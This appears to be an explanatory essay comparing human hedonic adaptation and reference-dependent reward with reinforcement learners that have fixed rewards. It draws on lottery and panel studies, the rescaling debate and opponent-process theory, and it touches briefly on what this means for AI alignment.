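# Hedonic adaptation and reference-dependent reward in humans, compared with learners whose reward is fixed

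## What it means to judge outcomes against a baseline

People often judge an outcome by how much better or worse it is than what they have now, what they used to have, or what they expected to get. If two people each earn 50,000 a year, but last year one earned 40,000 and the other earned 60,000, most observers would guess that the first is pleased and the second is not. Psychologists and economists use the term *reference point* for the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. In this example, the reference point is last year's pay.

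In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes two investors. One learns that her wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, the other that hers has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. Most readers will say that the first has more reason to be satisfied with her finances but that the second is happier today. Standard economics, following a 1738 essay by Daniel Bernoulli, attaches utility to states of wealth, so it can address only who has more reason to be satisfied. Prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, attaches utility to changes and weights losses more heavily than gains of equal size (loss aversion). Kahneman compares this focus on changes with perception, where water at 20°C feels warm to a hand that has been in much colder water and cool to one that has been in much warmer water.

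The two earners may both value the money itself and differ only in a mood that will fade as they get used to the new pay. This fading is called hedonic adaptation, and the claim that it is nearly complete is called the hedonic treadmill. Or they may value improvement itself, and would give up some pay over a career to keep getting raises. Their pleasure and disappointment may also just correct a mistaken expectation, and have little to do with what either person wants. In *Take in Your Hen*, the philosopher Alex Gregory asks whether happiness has gone wrong when it stops tracking how good someone's circumstances are in absolute terms, and he defends adaptation against that charge.

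Everyday speech covers all of this with the word "value". Reinforcement learning has separate words for the parts.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) contrast it with learning from labelled examples in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook. In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the learner the right action, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

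The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the formal version, with a can-collecting robot as one of its examples. At each time step, the learner, or *agent*, is in some *state* and picks an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. The robot's state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its charge is low, go home to recharge. Its reward is 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

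The agent's aim is a large total over time, which the textbook calls the *return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can that arrives ten steps from now counts as much as about 0.39 of a can that arrives on the next step, and a can on every step forever gives a return of 10. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows that policy.

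Reward and value can easily differ. In another of the chapter's examples, an agent wanders at random around a small grid, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square always gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands in a spot where it will probably hit the edge. Leaving another square gives a reward of 5, and that square's value is 5.3 because the agent lands in a better spot.

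Sutton and Barto write that rewards are somewhat like pleasure and pain, and that values are like a more farsighted judgement of how pleased to be with one's situation. The analogy is imperfect because human pleasures wear off, while the robot's reward for collecting a can stays the same.

### Learners with a fixed reward

The robot gets a reward of 1 for its ten-thousandth can, just as it did for its first, whether its morning has gone well or badly. It is a *fixed-reward learner*, a reinforcement learner whose reward for a given outcome is always the same number, whatever came before. A *reference-dependent reward* depends on the outcome's distance from a reference point, either alone or together with the outcome itself. A *habituating reward* is a reference-dependent reward whose reference point drifts towards recent outcomes.

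The definition depends on what counts as an "outcome". A state can include memories of the past and even, in one of the textbook's examples, the fact of having just been surprised. If the state includes last year's salary, a reward for pay rises is an ordinary function of the state. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that a problem whose reward depends on the agent's own condition can always be rewritten as a standard one with a larger state. "Fixed" therefore means that the reward depends only on the outcome itself, such as the can or the salary, and not on anything else a modeller might add to the state.

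A learner whose reward is fixed can still vary its behaviour. The same robot may search for cans when its battery is high and head home when it is low, although a can brings the same reward either way.

The −3 for a rescue also differs from a loss in prospect theory, because the robot's zero is a convention, whereas the two earners respond differently to pay above and below last year's level. If an engineer adds 3 to the reward on every step, a rescue brings 0 and an empty-handed step brings 3. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every state by the same amount, $3/(1-\gamma)$, or 30 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the robot's ranking of policies doesn't change. In a task that can end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. For example, a maze-runner that gets +1 per step instead of −1 does best by never leaving the maze.

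### Three places for a baseline

A baseline can be part of the reward, the signal that drives learning, or the resulting behaviour. The rest of the discussion depends on distinguishing these, because an observer can mistake a baseline in any one of them for a baseline in another.

To put it in the reward is to change what the agent collects. An artificial earner might receive its pay rise as reward, and nothing for the salary as such. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), write down a mixed version:

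$$f = w_1 \cdot \text{Objective} + w_2 \cdot \text{Expect} + w_3 \cdot \text{Compare}$$

"Objective" is the reward that belongs to the task. "Expect" is that reward minus the agent's earlier estimate of what the action was worth, and "Compare" sets the reward against a level the agent aspires to. The weights run from 0 to 1, and when those on "Expect" and "Compare" are zero, the formula gives an ordinary reward. Dubey and colleagues use the formula to separate two functions of reward. An objective reward defines the goal set by a designer or, more loosely, by evolution. A subjective reward is what the agent receives while it learns, and it may differ from the objective reward if the difference helps the agent reach that goal. Depending on the baseline, an agent with one in its reward may end up with a different goal from an agent without one.

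A baseline in the learning signal leaves the reward alone. Many algorithms learn from the *prediction error*, the difference between what the agent received, including its new prospects, and what it had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the current step and $V$ is the agent's current estimate of a state's value. When things turn out better than predicted, the estimate goes up, and when they turn out worse it comes down. Picture the two earners as simple learners of this sort. Let 10,000 of salary be one unit of reward and let only the current year matter, so that the error is just pay minus predicted pay. Each starts by predicting last year's salary, and each year moves the prediction halfway towards the salary that arrives. Three years on 50,000 then look like this:

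| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, either earner | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction error, pay rose from 40,000 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Prediction error, pay fell from 60,000 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Reward measured from last year's pay, pay rose | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward measured from last year's pay, pay fell | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction errors fade much as a mood does, and so do the rewards in the last two rows. But a learner with the fixed reward still gets 5 every year, and 50,000 beats 45,000 by exactly as much in the third year as in the first, so its goal has not changed even though its prediction errors have faded. If human pleasure behaves like a prediction error, then hedonic adaptation alone is weak evidence that people *want* relative things.

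Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also define an agent's happiness relative to its expectations. Part of it is payout, the reward received minus the reward expected, and part comes from news about the future. In their example, a free drink gives Mary some happiness, while bad news lowers what she can expect later. They reject the simpler idea that happiness is reward, partly because the robot's engineer could add a constant to every reward, which would greatly change the agent's happiness under that definition without changing its problem.

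Language model training can also judge outcomes against a baseline. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes group-based reinforcement learning as a prominent way to optimise such models. The reward is often fixed. In the set-up that *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes, a response earns 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two responses out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response gets a signal of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If six are correct, a correct response still earns a reward of 1, but its signal is only +0.25. If all eight are correct, every signal is zero, as *VERPO* (2026) notes for any group with identical rewards.

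The group average here is meant as a *learning baseline*, a quantity that an algorithm subtracts from reward to make learning steadier without changing which behaviour is best. However, the usual version of the method also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, and *Beyond Binary* points out that this division introduces a bias that depends on how difficult the task is.

Behaviour is the last of the three things that can be relative. A learner shows a *contrast effect* when it responds differently to the same outcome because earlier outcomes were worse or better. Suppose the earner whose pay fell starts applying for other jobs, and the earner whose pay rose does not. A reward for pay rises might explain this. But the earner whose pay fell may also have a mortgage that made sense on 60,000, good reason to think another employer would still pay 60,000, or expectations that are out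 of date. An agent with a fixed reward could apply for jobs for any of these last three reasons. Relative behaviour is the easiest of the three to observe, but it gives the least evidence about where the baseline is.

### What the reward was and what the learner comes to value

A reward also differs from a value in the ordinary sense of something a person or system cares about. (The "value" of a state, above, is only a forecast of reward.) According to the textbook, the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward. That defines the problem, but it doesn't necessarily describe what happens inside a trained system.

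The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that learners trained with reward usually don't come to want reward itself. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends", and few of those thoughts were about reward. Likewise, if a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin, the training strengthens whatever computations got the litter into the bin. The robot may come to care about tidy rooms rather than the button. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced creatures that mostly care about other things.

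The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. It covers only training methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. It doesn't rule out that a system could come to care about reward, at least secondarily. It also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward before it receives any. Even so, what a trainer rewards and what the trained system ends up caring about are separate facts, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

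For the two earners, this adds a step between what the brain rewards and what the person values. If the human brain does reward improvement rather than level, a person might come to value getting ahead, or might come to value the craft, colleagues and house that were present when the improvements came. Similarly, a machine trained on a relative reward need not care how outcomes compare with a baseline, while one trained on a fixed reward might come to care about this.

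### The question for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, or what is good for them. If relative reward shaped human values, would a learner without it form different values? Would the difference be harmful, harmless or useful?

A lack of hedonic adaptation might be harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Getting bored may be one of those details. A mind that never got bored might find the best experience available and repeat it indefinitely, and most people would see that as a loss even if the mind itself didn't mind. A summary of Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) raises a related concern about people, that deleting the hedonic treadmill altogether comes close to tampering with boredom.

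The rival suspicion is that relative reward is a mechanism that helps animals learn in a changing world but mostly leaves them dissatisfied. Dubey and colleagues call habituation and comparison "two tragic relativities" and connect them with a cycle of endless wanting. On this view, a machine could lack both without losing anything people care about on reflection. It would still seek novelty when that helped it achieve its goals, and it might serve people better because it didn't share their restlessness.

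## How far people adapt to good and bad events

How much relative reward could have shaped human values depends on how relative human feelings are. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this by asking people how happy or satisfied they are after weddings, redundancies, injuries and lottery wins. For a long time, most of them thought people get used to almost anything. Larger studies have since found events that people don't get used to, and researchers now also disagree about whether a score of 7 out of 10 meant the same thing in 2020 as in 1990.

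### From colour vision to the treadmill

The idea behind the treadmill began as an account of how people see colour. The psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory from the 1930s onwards, and Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces its path from colour vision into general psychology and then economics. According to the theory, people judge a stimulus by its distance from a weighted average of the stimuli that form its context, including past ones:

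$$J = k\,(x - A), \qquad A = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n$$

$J$ is the judgement, $x$ is the strength of the present stimulus (usually on a logarithmic scale), and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the stimuli in its context, whose weights add up to 1. The average $A$ is the *adaptation level*, the reference point. The constant $k$ is the person's sensitivity to differences.

The formula allows for two kinds of adaptation. $A$ can catch up with $x$, so that a higher salary stops feeling like a gain, although a bonus on top of it still pleases. Or $k$ can fall, so that the person reacts less to any difference. For example, someone who has lived in a war zone for years may react less to each new injury.

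Suppose someone's week holds three pleasures, worth 4, 5 and 6. With equal weights and $k = 1$, the adaptation level is 5, and the best of the three, breakfast with a friend, feels like +1. If the person then wins a lottery and the win is worth 25, the adaptation level rises to 10 and the same breakfast feels like −4. Later the win recedes into the past, and the money buys new pleasures worth 9 each. These feel good for a while, but once they make up most of the average, they feel close to 0.

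If $A$ is the plain average of everything a person has lived through, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so every life is neutral in total. This strong conclusion follows from the definition of an average alone.

In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the theory to happiness as a whole and described a "hedonic treadmill". In their account, people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, but they keep striving because they wrongly believe that the next achievement will be different. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote Brickman and Campbell's conclusion that pleasure, as a goal, is "an ever-receding illusion". People could escape the treadmill only if they stopped evaluating things altogether. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, compare the proposed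 mechanism to smell, since people soon stop noticing a scent that stays in the room. They point out that the theory, taken literally, implies that a sick beggar without family or friends is as happy as a healthy billionaire with plenty of both.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence came seven years later from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took significantly less pleasure than the controls in everyday events, which fits the breakfast example.

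The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, though many readers concluded that neither fortune nor disaster makes much difference. Diener and colleagues calculated that the gap was about 0.75 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread), which most psychologists would call large. The victims' average was still above the middle of the scale, which surprised people who expected misery. Diener and colleagues point out that this shows outsiders are bad at predicting how disabled people feel, not that the disabled people had adapted.

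The finding about the winners is weak for a different reason. In *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018) converted it to a gain of 0.014 standard deviations in happiness per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was $1.18 million. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, the 95% confidence interval for an average winner runs from about 0.4 standard deviations below the controls to more than 0.7 above them. The data are therefore compatible with winners being anywhere from no happier than the controls to much happier.

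The study also looked at each person only once. Some of the winners had won only a month earlier, and nobody had measured how happy the participants were beforehand. Clark, Diener and colleagues note in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008) that people with spinal injuries may have been unusually happy before the accident, perhaps because outgoing people do more of the things that cause such injuries. If so, comparing them with the average person understates how much happiness they lost.

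### Following the same people for years

A panel study avoids this problem by interviewing the same people every year. Clark and colleagues used twenty yearly rounds of a large German panel, from 1984 to 2003. Their main sample contains more than 130,000 ratings of overall life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Their statistical model gives each person a separate baseline, allows for changes in income, health and age, and estimates how far the person's ratings depart from the baseline in each year after an event. The estimates stay level if people don't adapt and shrink to zero if they adapt fully.

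The table gives the estimates for the first year and for five or more years after the event, in points on the 0–10 scale. Estimates in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Event | Men, first year | Men, 5+ years | Women, first year | Women, 5+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.76 | −0.52 | −0.53 | (−0.15) |
| Marriage | +0.31 | (−0.08) | +0.39 | −0.16 |
| Divorce | (−0.07) | +0.56 | (−0.05) | +0.30 |
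| Death of spouse | −1.02 | +0.31 | −1.02 | +0.32 |
| Birth of a child | (+0.06) | (−0.06) | +0.18 | (−0.05) |
| Layoff | −0.25 | (+0.06) | −0.14 | (0.00) |

Most of these rows fit the hedonic treadmill. The boost from marriage is gone by the third year. The death of a spouse has the largest immediate effect, a drop of about one point, but most of that drop is recovered within two years. Mothers are more satisfied at first after a baby is born, but when the child is two or three, both parents report lower satisfaction than before. They don't return to about where they started until five years after the birth.

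Unemployment is the exception, at least for men, who don't get used to being without work. Men who stay unemployed are 0.76 points down in the first year, 0.78 in the second and 0.85 in the fifth. The drop is somewhat smaller after five years or more, but that figure rests on only 70 observations, and the apparent recovery among women rests on 33. These estimates cover only people who are still unemployed. Germans seem to get over a layoff within two or three years, but the layoff estimates include people who have since found other work.

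Satisfaction also changes before the event, which makes it hard to choose a baseline. In the year before a divorce, men's satisfaction is already down 0.49 points. In the year before a wedding, it is up 0.32 points, slightly more than in the first year of marriage. If the year before a divorce were used as the baseline, divorce would appear to make men happier immediately.

Choices of this kind may help explain why the 2008 German study found full adaptation to divorce and the death of a spouse while other papers found lasting effects. According to Diener and colleagues, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, using the same panel, found that widows and widowers took about eight years to recover and didn't quite recover fully. They also report lasting drops after divorce and layoff from other work on the panel by Richard Lucas, one of the four. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of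 Subjective Well-Being*, a review of the panel studies, likewise lists divorce and the death of a spouse among the events with lasting effects. How fully people adapt to these two events therefore depends on the statistical model, and neither result should carry much weight alone. For unemployment, the different methods all show incomplete adaptation at best.

The evidence is clearer for severe disability. Lucas followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Diener and colleagues report that he found moderate to large drops in satisfaction and very little recovery. People with an official rating of 100% disability were 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level. Answers in the German panel have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so this drop would be more than 2 points out of 10, nearly three times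 the effect of a man's first year of unemployment. It is also larger than the gap in the 1978 study. Accident victims would show this pattern if they start out happier than average, but the two groups may differ in other ways too.

The effects of minor events do fade quickly. Diener and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which good and bad events predicted happiness only if they had happened in the past two months. Many of those events were fairly mundane, though, so generalising from them to the loss of a limb would be a mistake.

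### Swedish lottery winners, 5 to 22 years on

People may adapt more readily to good fortune than to bad events such as unemployment and disability. Lotteries allow a cleaner test than most kinds of good fortune because chance decides who gets how much. In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They compared players only within groups where the size of the prize was random, such as people who had won the same type of prize in the same year under the same prize plan. The prizes totaled $277 million. The survey's cover letter didn't mention lotteries, to avoid prompting anyone, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they saw the answers.

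For every $100,000 won, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, and satisfaction with personal finances was 0.067 higher. Happiness was 0.016 higher and an index of mental health was 0.013 higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The effect on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. It was 0.058 among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, although early and late winners may differ in ways other than how long ago they won.

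These numbers are small. If Swedes' answers vary as much as Germans' do, a $100,000 prize adds less than a tenth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. But a prize of that size paid out over twenty years is only about $6,000 a year. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted the prizes to yearly income, the effect on life satisfaction was about as large as the ordinary difference between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. For happiness and mental health, it was about a third as large.

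Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners spent their windfalls slowly and cut back only a little on work, so the money lasted. If they had spent it all within two years, a later return to normal satisfaction would not have been evidence of adaptation, because their circumstances would have returned to normal too.

The gap between satisfaction and happiness is harder to interpret. People's answers to the two questions are highly correlated (0.86), yet the researchers can firmly reject the idea that wealth affects both equally. The satisfaction question asks people to evaluate their lives. The mental health questions ask how often they have had various good and bad feelings in the past two weeks, and the happiness question falls somewhere in between. Kahneman's two investors illustrate a similar difference, since one had more reason to be satisfied with her finances and the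 other was happier that day.

The study rules out complete adaptation in the winners' life satisfaction. Because it surveyed nobody in the first five years after the wins, it can't rule out that life satisfaction started higher and fell part of the way back. It also can't show whether the winners' everyday mood adapted, since mood may have risen and then faded, or may never have risen much.

### When the scale moves

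Economists describe a similar treadmill for whole countries. In 1974, Richard Easterlin pointed out that average happiness in the United States had stayed roughly flat while income per head rose, even though richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time. This contrast is called the *Easterlin paradox*. Researchers have since reported it in Germany, Britain, Japan and elsewhere, although critics argue that reported happiness has risen. *Economic growth and the human lot* summarises Easterlin's explanation that growth makes people happier, other things being equal, but also raises their aspirations, which depend heavily on the incomes of the people around them.

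The Swedish results don't contradict this. A lottery win makes someone richer relative to their neighbours, whereas economic growth makes the neighbours richer too. Winners could therefore stay more satisfied for decades even if growth made nobody more satisfied.

Another possible explanation is that people have become happier but also stricter about what they rate as an 8. Such a change in how people use a rating scale is called *rescaling*, and it would undermine other comparisons of satisfaction over time as well as the paradox. Wunder, in *Adaptation to Income Over Time*, says these comparisons are only meaningful if people's standards of judgement haven't changed, and calls this a weak point of satisfaction measures.

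Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, treats a satisfaction score as a reading on a ruler whose ends are the worst and best lives that a person has in mind. With evenly spaced marks, the reading is

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{h - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

where $h$ is how well the person's life actually feels, and $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the two ends. The ruler can stretch, if only the best imaginable life improves, or it can shift, if both ends move up together. Here is an invented example of each.

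| | Early survey | Later, stretched scale | Later, shifted scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst life in mind | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best life in mind | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| How the person's life feels | 7 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Reported score | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reported drop after a job loss that costs 0.7 units of feeling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In both later surveys, the person feels much better and still answers 7. But on the stretched scale, the same misfortune lowers the score by fewer points. Harrison's method relies on this. If big life events still hurt or please people as much as they used to, but their measured effects shrink over the decades, the scale has probably stretched.

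Harrison applied the method to about 650,000 observations from the German panel, covering 1991 to 2022. He measured the immediate effects of unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship, and moving in with a partner. On average, the measured effects fell by about 35% over the period. The effect of unemployment, for example, went from about −0.6 points to about −0.3. If stretching explains the whole fall, recent scores would need to be multiplied by about 1.5 to be comparable with scores from the early 1990s, and German happiness would have been rising throughout the period.

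Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025) reached an even larger estimate with a different method, comparing people's memories of how happy they used to be with the scores they gave at the time. Harrison reports their estimate that recent life satisfaction in the United States could be 80 to 140% higher than the reported scores, depending on the assumptions. Their result holds only if people's memories are no more or less biased now than in the past.

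### Reasons to doubt that the stretch is large

The effects behind Harrison's average vary a good deal. The effects of unemployment and of moving in with a partner clearly shrank, and the effect of a new relationship may have shrunk too. The effect of separation did not shrink, and the estimate for the death of a partner grew by nearly 20%. If people had stretched the scale they use to report how they feel, all of these effects should have shrunk. Harrison fairly replies that the estimate for bereavement is very imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 37% fall to a 72% rise. But the case for stretching then rests mainly on a few events, and each of those effects could have shrunk for its own reasons, for example because unemployment in Germany became less miserable.

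No satisfaction survey can show whether people have become less sensitive to events or have stretched the scale they report on, because both would produce the same answers. In Helson's formula, halving $k$ halves a person's reaction to every event, and doubling the range of satisfaction the scale covers halves the reported reaction. Harrison finds it more plausible that the scale changed, since he knows of no good theory that explains why several quite different events would all start to affect people less at the same time. The decline in reported reactions remains after he controls for age and for how common each event is.

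The decline also remains when he controls for income and for the incomes of comparable people. He acknowledges that this is a problem for the usual explanation. If rising material aspirations had stretched the scale, these controls should have removed much of the decline.

The size of the correction is also suspicious. Average life satisfaction in Germany is about 7.4, and dividing this by 0.65 gives a little over 11. The average German today would then have a better life than the best one Germans had in mind in the early 1990s, which is possible but hard to believe. When Harrison leaves out people who had already been through an event, the fall is only about 20%, which would put today's average at a more believable 9.2. He treats his main figure as an upper bound on the bias from stretching, and notes that there would be no hidden gain if the bottom of the scale had moved down by about 4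 points.

Other methods have mostly found less rescaling. Some researchers ask respondents to rate the life of the same fictional person, so that differences in the ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. According to Harrison's review, these studies typically find modest effects, and studies based on memory suggest that rescaling affects around 10% of respondents. Caspar Kaiser (2022) found that correcting for rescaling left most estimates of what makes people satisfied about the same size. All of these methods rely on strong assumptions, but it would be odd if they all missed a stretch of 50%.

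People could also rescale within their own lifetimes, which bears directly on adaptation. Harrison cites Kahneman's suggestion that people with spinal injuries seem to adapt because they judge their lives by more modest standards than before. A woman who answers 7 both before her husband's death and five years after it may feel as good as she used to, or she may mean something different by a 7.

This doubt applies more to the evidence that people adapt to some events than to the evidence that they fail to adapt to others. After a disaster, people are likely to lower their standards, which raises their scores. Rescaling could therefore create the appearance of recovery where there was none, but it couldn't easily create the lasting drops after unemployment and disability. If anything, the true drops would be larger than the measured ones. Likewise, a lottery winner whose standards went up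 would report too little satisfaction, so rescaling couldn't easily explain why the Swedish winners reported more.

### A partial and uneven adaptation

The evidence contradicts the treadmill theory's claim that everyone returns to neutral. Diener and colleagues report that about three quarters of the samples in one review had more positive than negative feelings, and that 80% of people in a large international survey called themselves very or quite happy. People who do return to a baseline return to their own, which depends partly on temperament. Identical twins raised apart are much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins raised apart.

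A person's baseline can also change over their life. In a 17-year German study that Diener and colleagues describe, 24% of people were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five, and for 9% the change was about two standard deviations or more. Averages such as those in the table of life events therefore combine people who returned to their baseline with people who never did.

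It is less clear why people adapt to some things and not to others. *Is Happiness Relative?* offers one explanation, which is that contentment comes from comparing life with one's standards, and these adjust, but happiness also depends on how well life meets basic needs, which are innate and don't adjust to just any conditions. This fits severe disability fairly well. It fits long-term unemployment only if steady work meets a basic need that its income doesn't, since the German estimates already account for income.

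Unemployment is also hard to explain if reward is purely a prediction error. A man in his fifth year without work is hardly surprised by it any more, but his satisfaction is as low as it was in the first. Dubey and colleagues' formula combines an objective reward with two relative ones. In humans, the weight on the objective part can't be zero, at least if life satisfaction is any guide to what the brain rewards. The weights on the relative parts can't be zero either, because newlyweds don't stay as pleased as they were in their first year.

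## The theory that every strong feeling triggers an opposing one

The German panel mostly shows how people feel while a marriage or a spell of unemployment continues. When the cause of a feeling goes away, people often don't return straight to normal. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) opens with an invented example of a woman who finds a lump in her breast and is terrified. After a few hours she is only tense. Then her doctor tells her it is a blocked gland and nothing to worry about, and she leaves his office euphoric, greeting strangers in the street. A few hours later she is back to her usual self.

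The American psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit thought that most strong feelings peak soon after their cause appears, then sink to a steady level while the cause remains. When the cause goes, in their account, the feeling turns into something like its opposite, which then fades. They took their explanation from colour vision, where a red light leaves a green afterimage. An *opponent process* is a slow reaction that feels opposite to the one that triggered it, outlasts that trigger and grows with repetition.

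### A fast process and a slow one

In the theory, a stimulus such as a drug or a shock sets off an *a-process*, the direct emotional reaction. The a-process starts at once, varies in strength with the stimulus, and stops when the stimulus stops. The a-process sets off a *b-process*, an opposite feeling that builds up and fades slowly. At any moment, the person feels the difference between the two.

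Repetition hardly changes the a-process, but it makes the b-process start sooner, grow larger and last longer. Solomon and Corbit compare this to an immune system that produces antibodies faster with each infection. If the stimulus is absent long enough, the b-process weakens again.

A minimal version in symbols is

$$\text{felt}_t = a_t - b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + r\,(k\,a_t - b_t)$$

At each step, $b$ moves a fraction $r$ of the way towards $k$ times $a$, so $k$ is the share of the original feeling that the b-process eventually cancels. Suppose a drug gives $a = 10$ for five steps and then wears off all at once, with $r = 0.5$ and $b$ starting from zero. Let $k$ be 0.5 for someone new to the drug and 0.9 for an experienced user.

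| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Felt, first exposure | +10 | +7.5 | +6.3 | +5.6 | +5.3 | −4.8 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Felt, practised user | +10 | +5.5 | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.6 | −8.7 | −4.4 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

By the fifth step, the same dose gives the practised user less than a third of the pleasure it gives the novice (*tolerance*). When the drug wears off, the practised user feels almost twice as bad as the novice (*withdrawal*). The single change in $k$ produces both effects.

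The table wrongly shows the practised user still getting an initial rush of +10. Practised opiate users lose the rush too, partly because they rarely start from zero. If the practised user takes another dose at step 7, $b$ is still at 4.4, so the dose begins at +5.6. Without it he would be at −4.4. The dose still lifts how he feels by 10 points at once, as it did on the first day, but 4.4 of those points now only bring him back to neutral.

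The novice's feelings, including the after-reaction, add up to 25, while the practised user's add up to 5. In general, the total is $1-k$ times what the a-process alone would have given. When $k = 1$, the total for every pleasure is zero, much as every life is neutral in the plain-average version of Helson's theory, and when $k$ is above 1, the episode brings more bad feeling than good.

Chou and D’Orsogna (2022), in *A mathematical model of reward-mediated learning in drug addiction*, derive the same kind of total for a drug that wears off gradually. Their three worked cases correspond to $k$ values of about 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8. At 0.5 the experience is pleasant throughout, because the drug fades too slowly for the small b-process to overtake it. At 0.9 it ends in discomfort but is pleasant on balance, and at 1.8 it is unpleasant on balance. Each dose in their model strengthens the b-process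 and slows its decay, so a user can move from the pleasant case to the unpleasant one, and people with a strong b-process are most at risk. These results are derived from the theory rather than from data on drug users.

### How this differs from a drifting reference point

A drifting reference point explains why pleasure in a new salary fades while the salary lasts. Solomon and Corbit's theory concerns what happens when the stimulus stops, which is that the feeling passes neutral and becomes its opposite.

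The overshoot alone doesn't separate the two ideas, though, because a reference point that has drifted upwards also makes a return to the old level feel like a loss, as it did for the lottery winner whose breakfast fell to −4. When $k = 1$, $b$ is a running average of recent values of $a$, so the formula describes a drifting reference point. The overshoot does rule out the idea that people have merely become less sensitive, since that would weaken the original feeling but wouldn't produce an opposite one afterwards.

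The theory differs from a drifting reference point mainly in that $k$ grows with repeated exposure. If a reference point always drifts at the same rate, and has time to drift back between exposures, the hundredth exposure should end in the same slump as the first. Solomon and Corbit predict a deeper slump, even though the feeling just before it has become weaker. They point out that simple contrast predicts the opposite, with the worst letdown after the strongest feeling. Evidence for their theory would therefore be a reaction that shrinks with repetition while its after-reaction grows.

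### What Solomon measured and what he only observed

Solomon collected the evidence in a 1980 review, *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*. Some of it comes from controlled measurements, and some is little more than anecdote.

Heart-rate measurements in dogs fit the theory best. Researchers gave the dogs ten-second shocks to the hind paws. Solomon and Corbit report that in some dogs new to the procedure, the heart sped up by 150 beats a minute. When the shock ended, the heart rate often fell to 20 or 30 beats below normal and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shock itself raised the heart rate little or not at all, but the drop afterwards was sometimes more than 50 beats, and recovery took two to five minutes. A running average that resets within minutes can't easily explain this change, which builds up over days.

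It is less clear whether the dogs felt the opposite of fear. Solomon assumes that heart rate tracks emotion, but physiologists already knew the slowing as "vagal overshoot", which might happen without any pleasure. The dogs' behaviour also changed. At first they were stealthy and unfriendly when released, but later they rushed about wagging their tails in what the experimenters called "a fit of joy". The experimenters knew what had happened to the dogs, which may have influenced this description.

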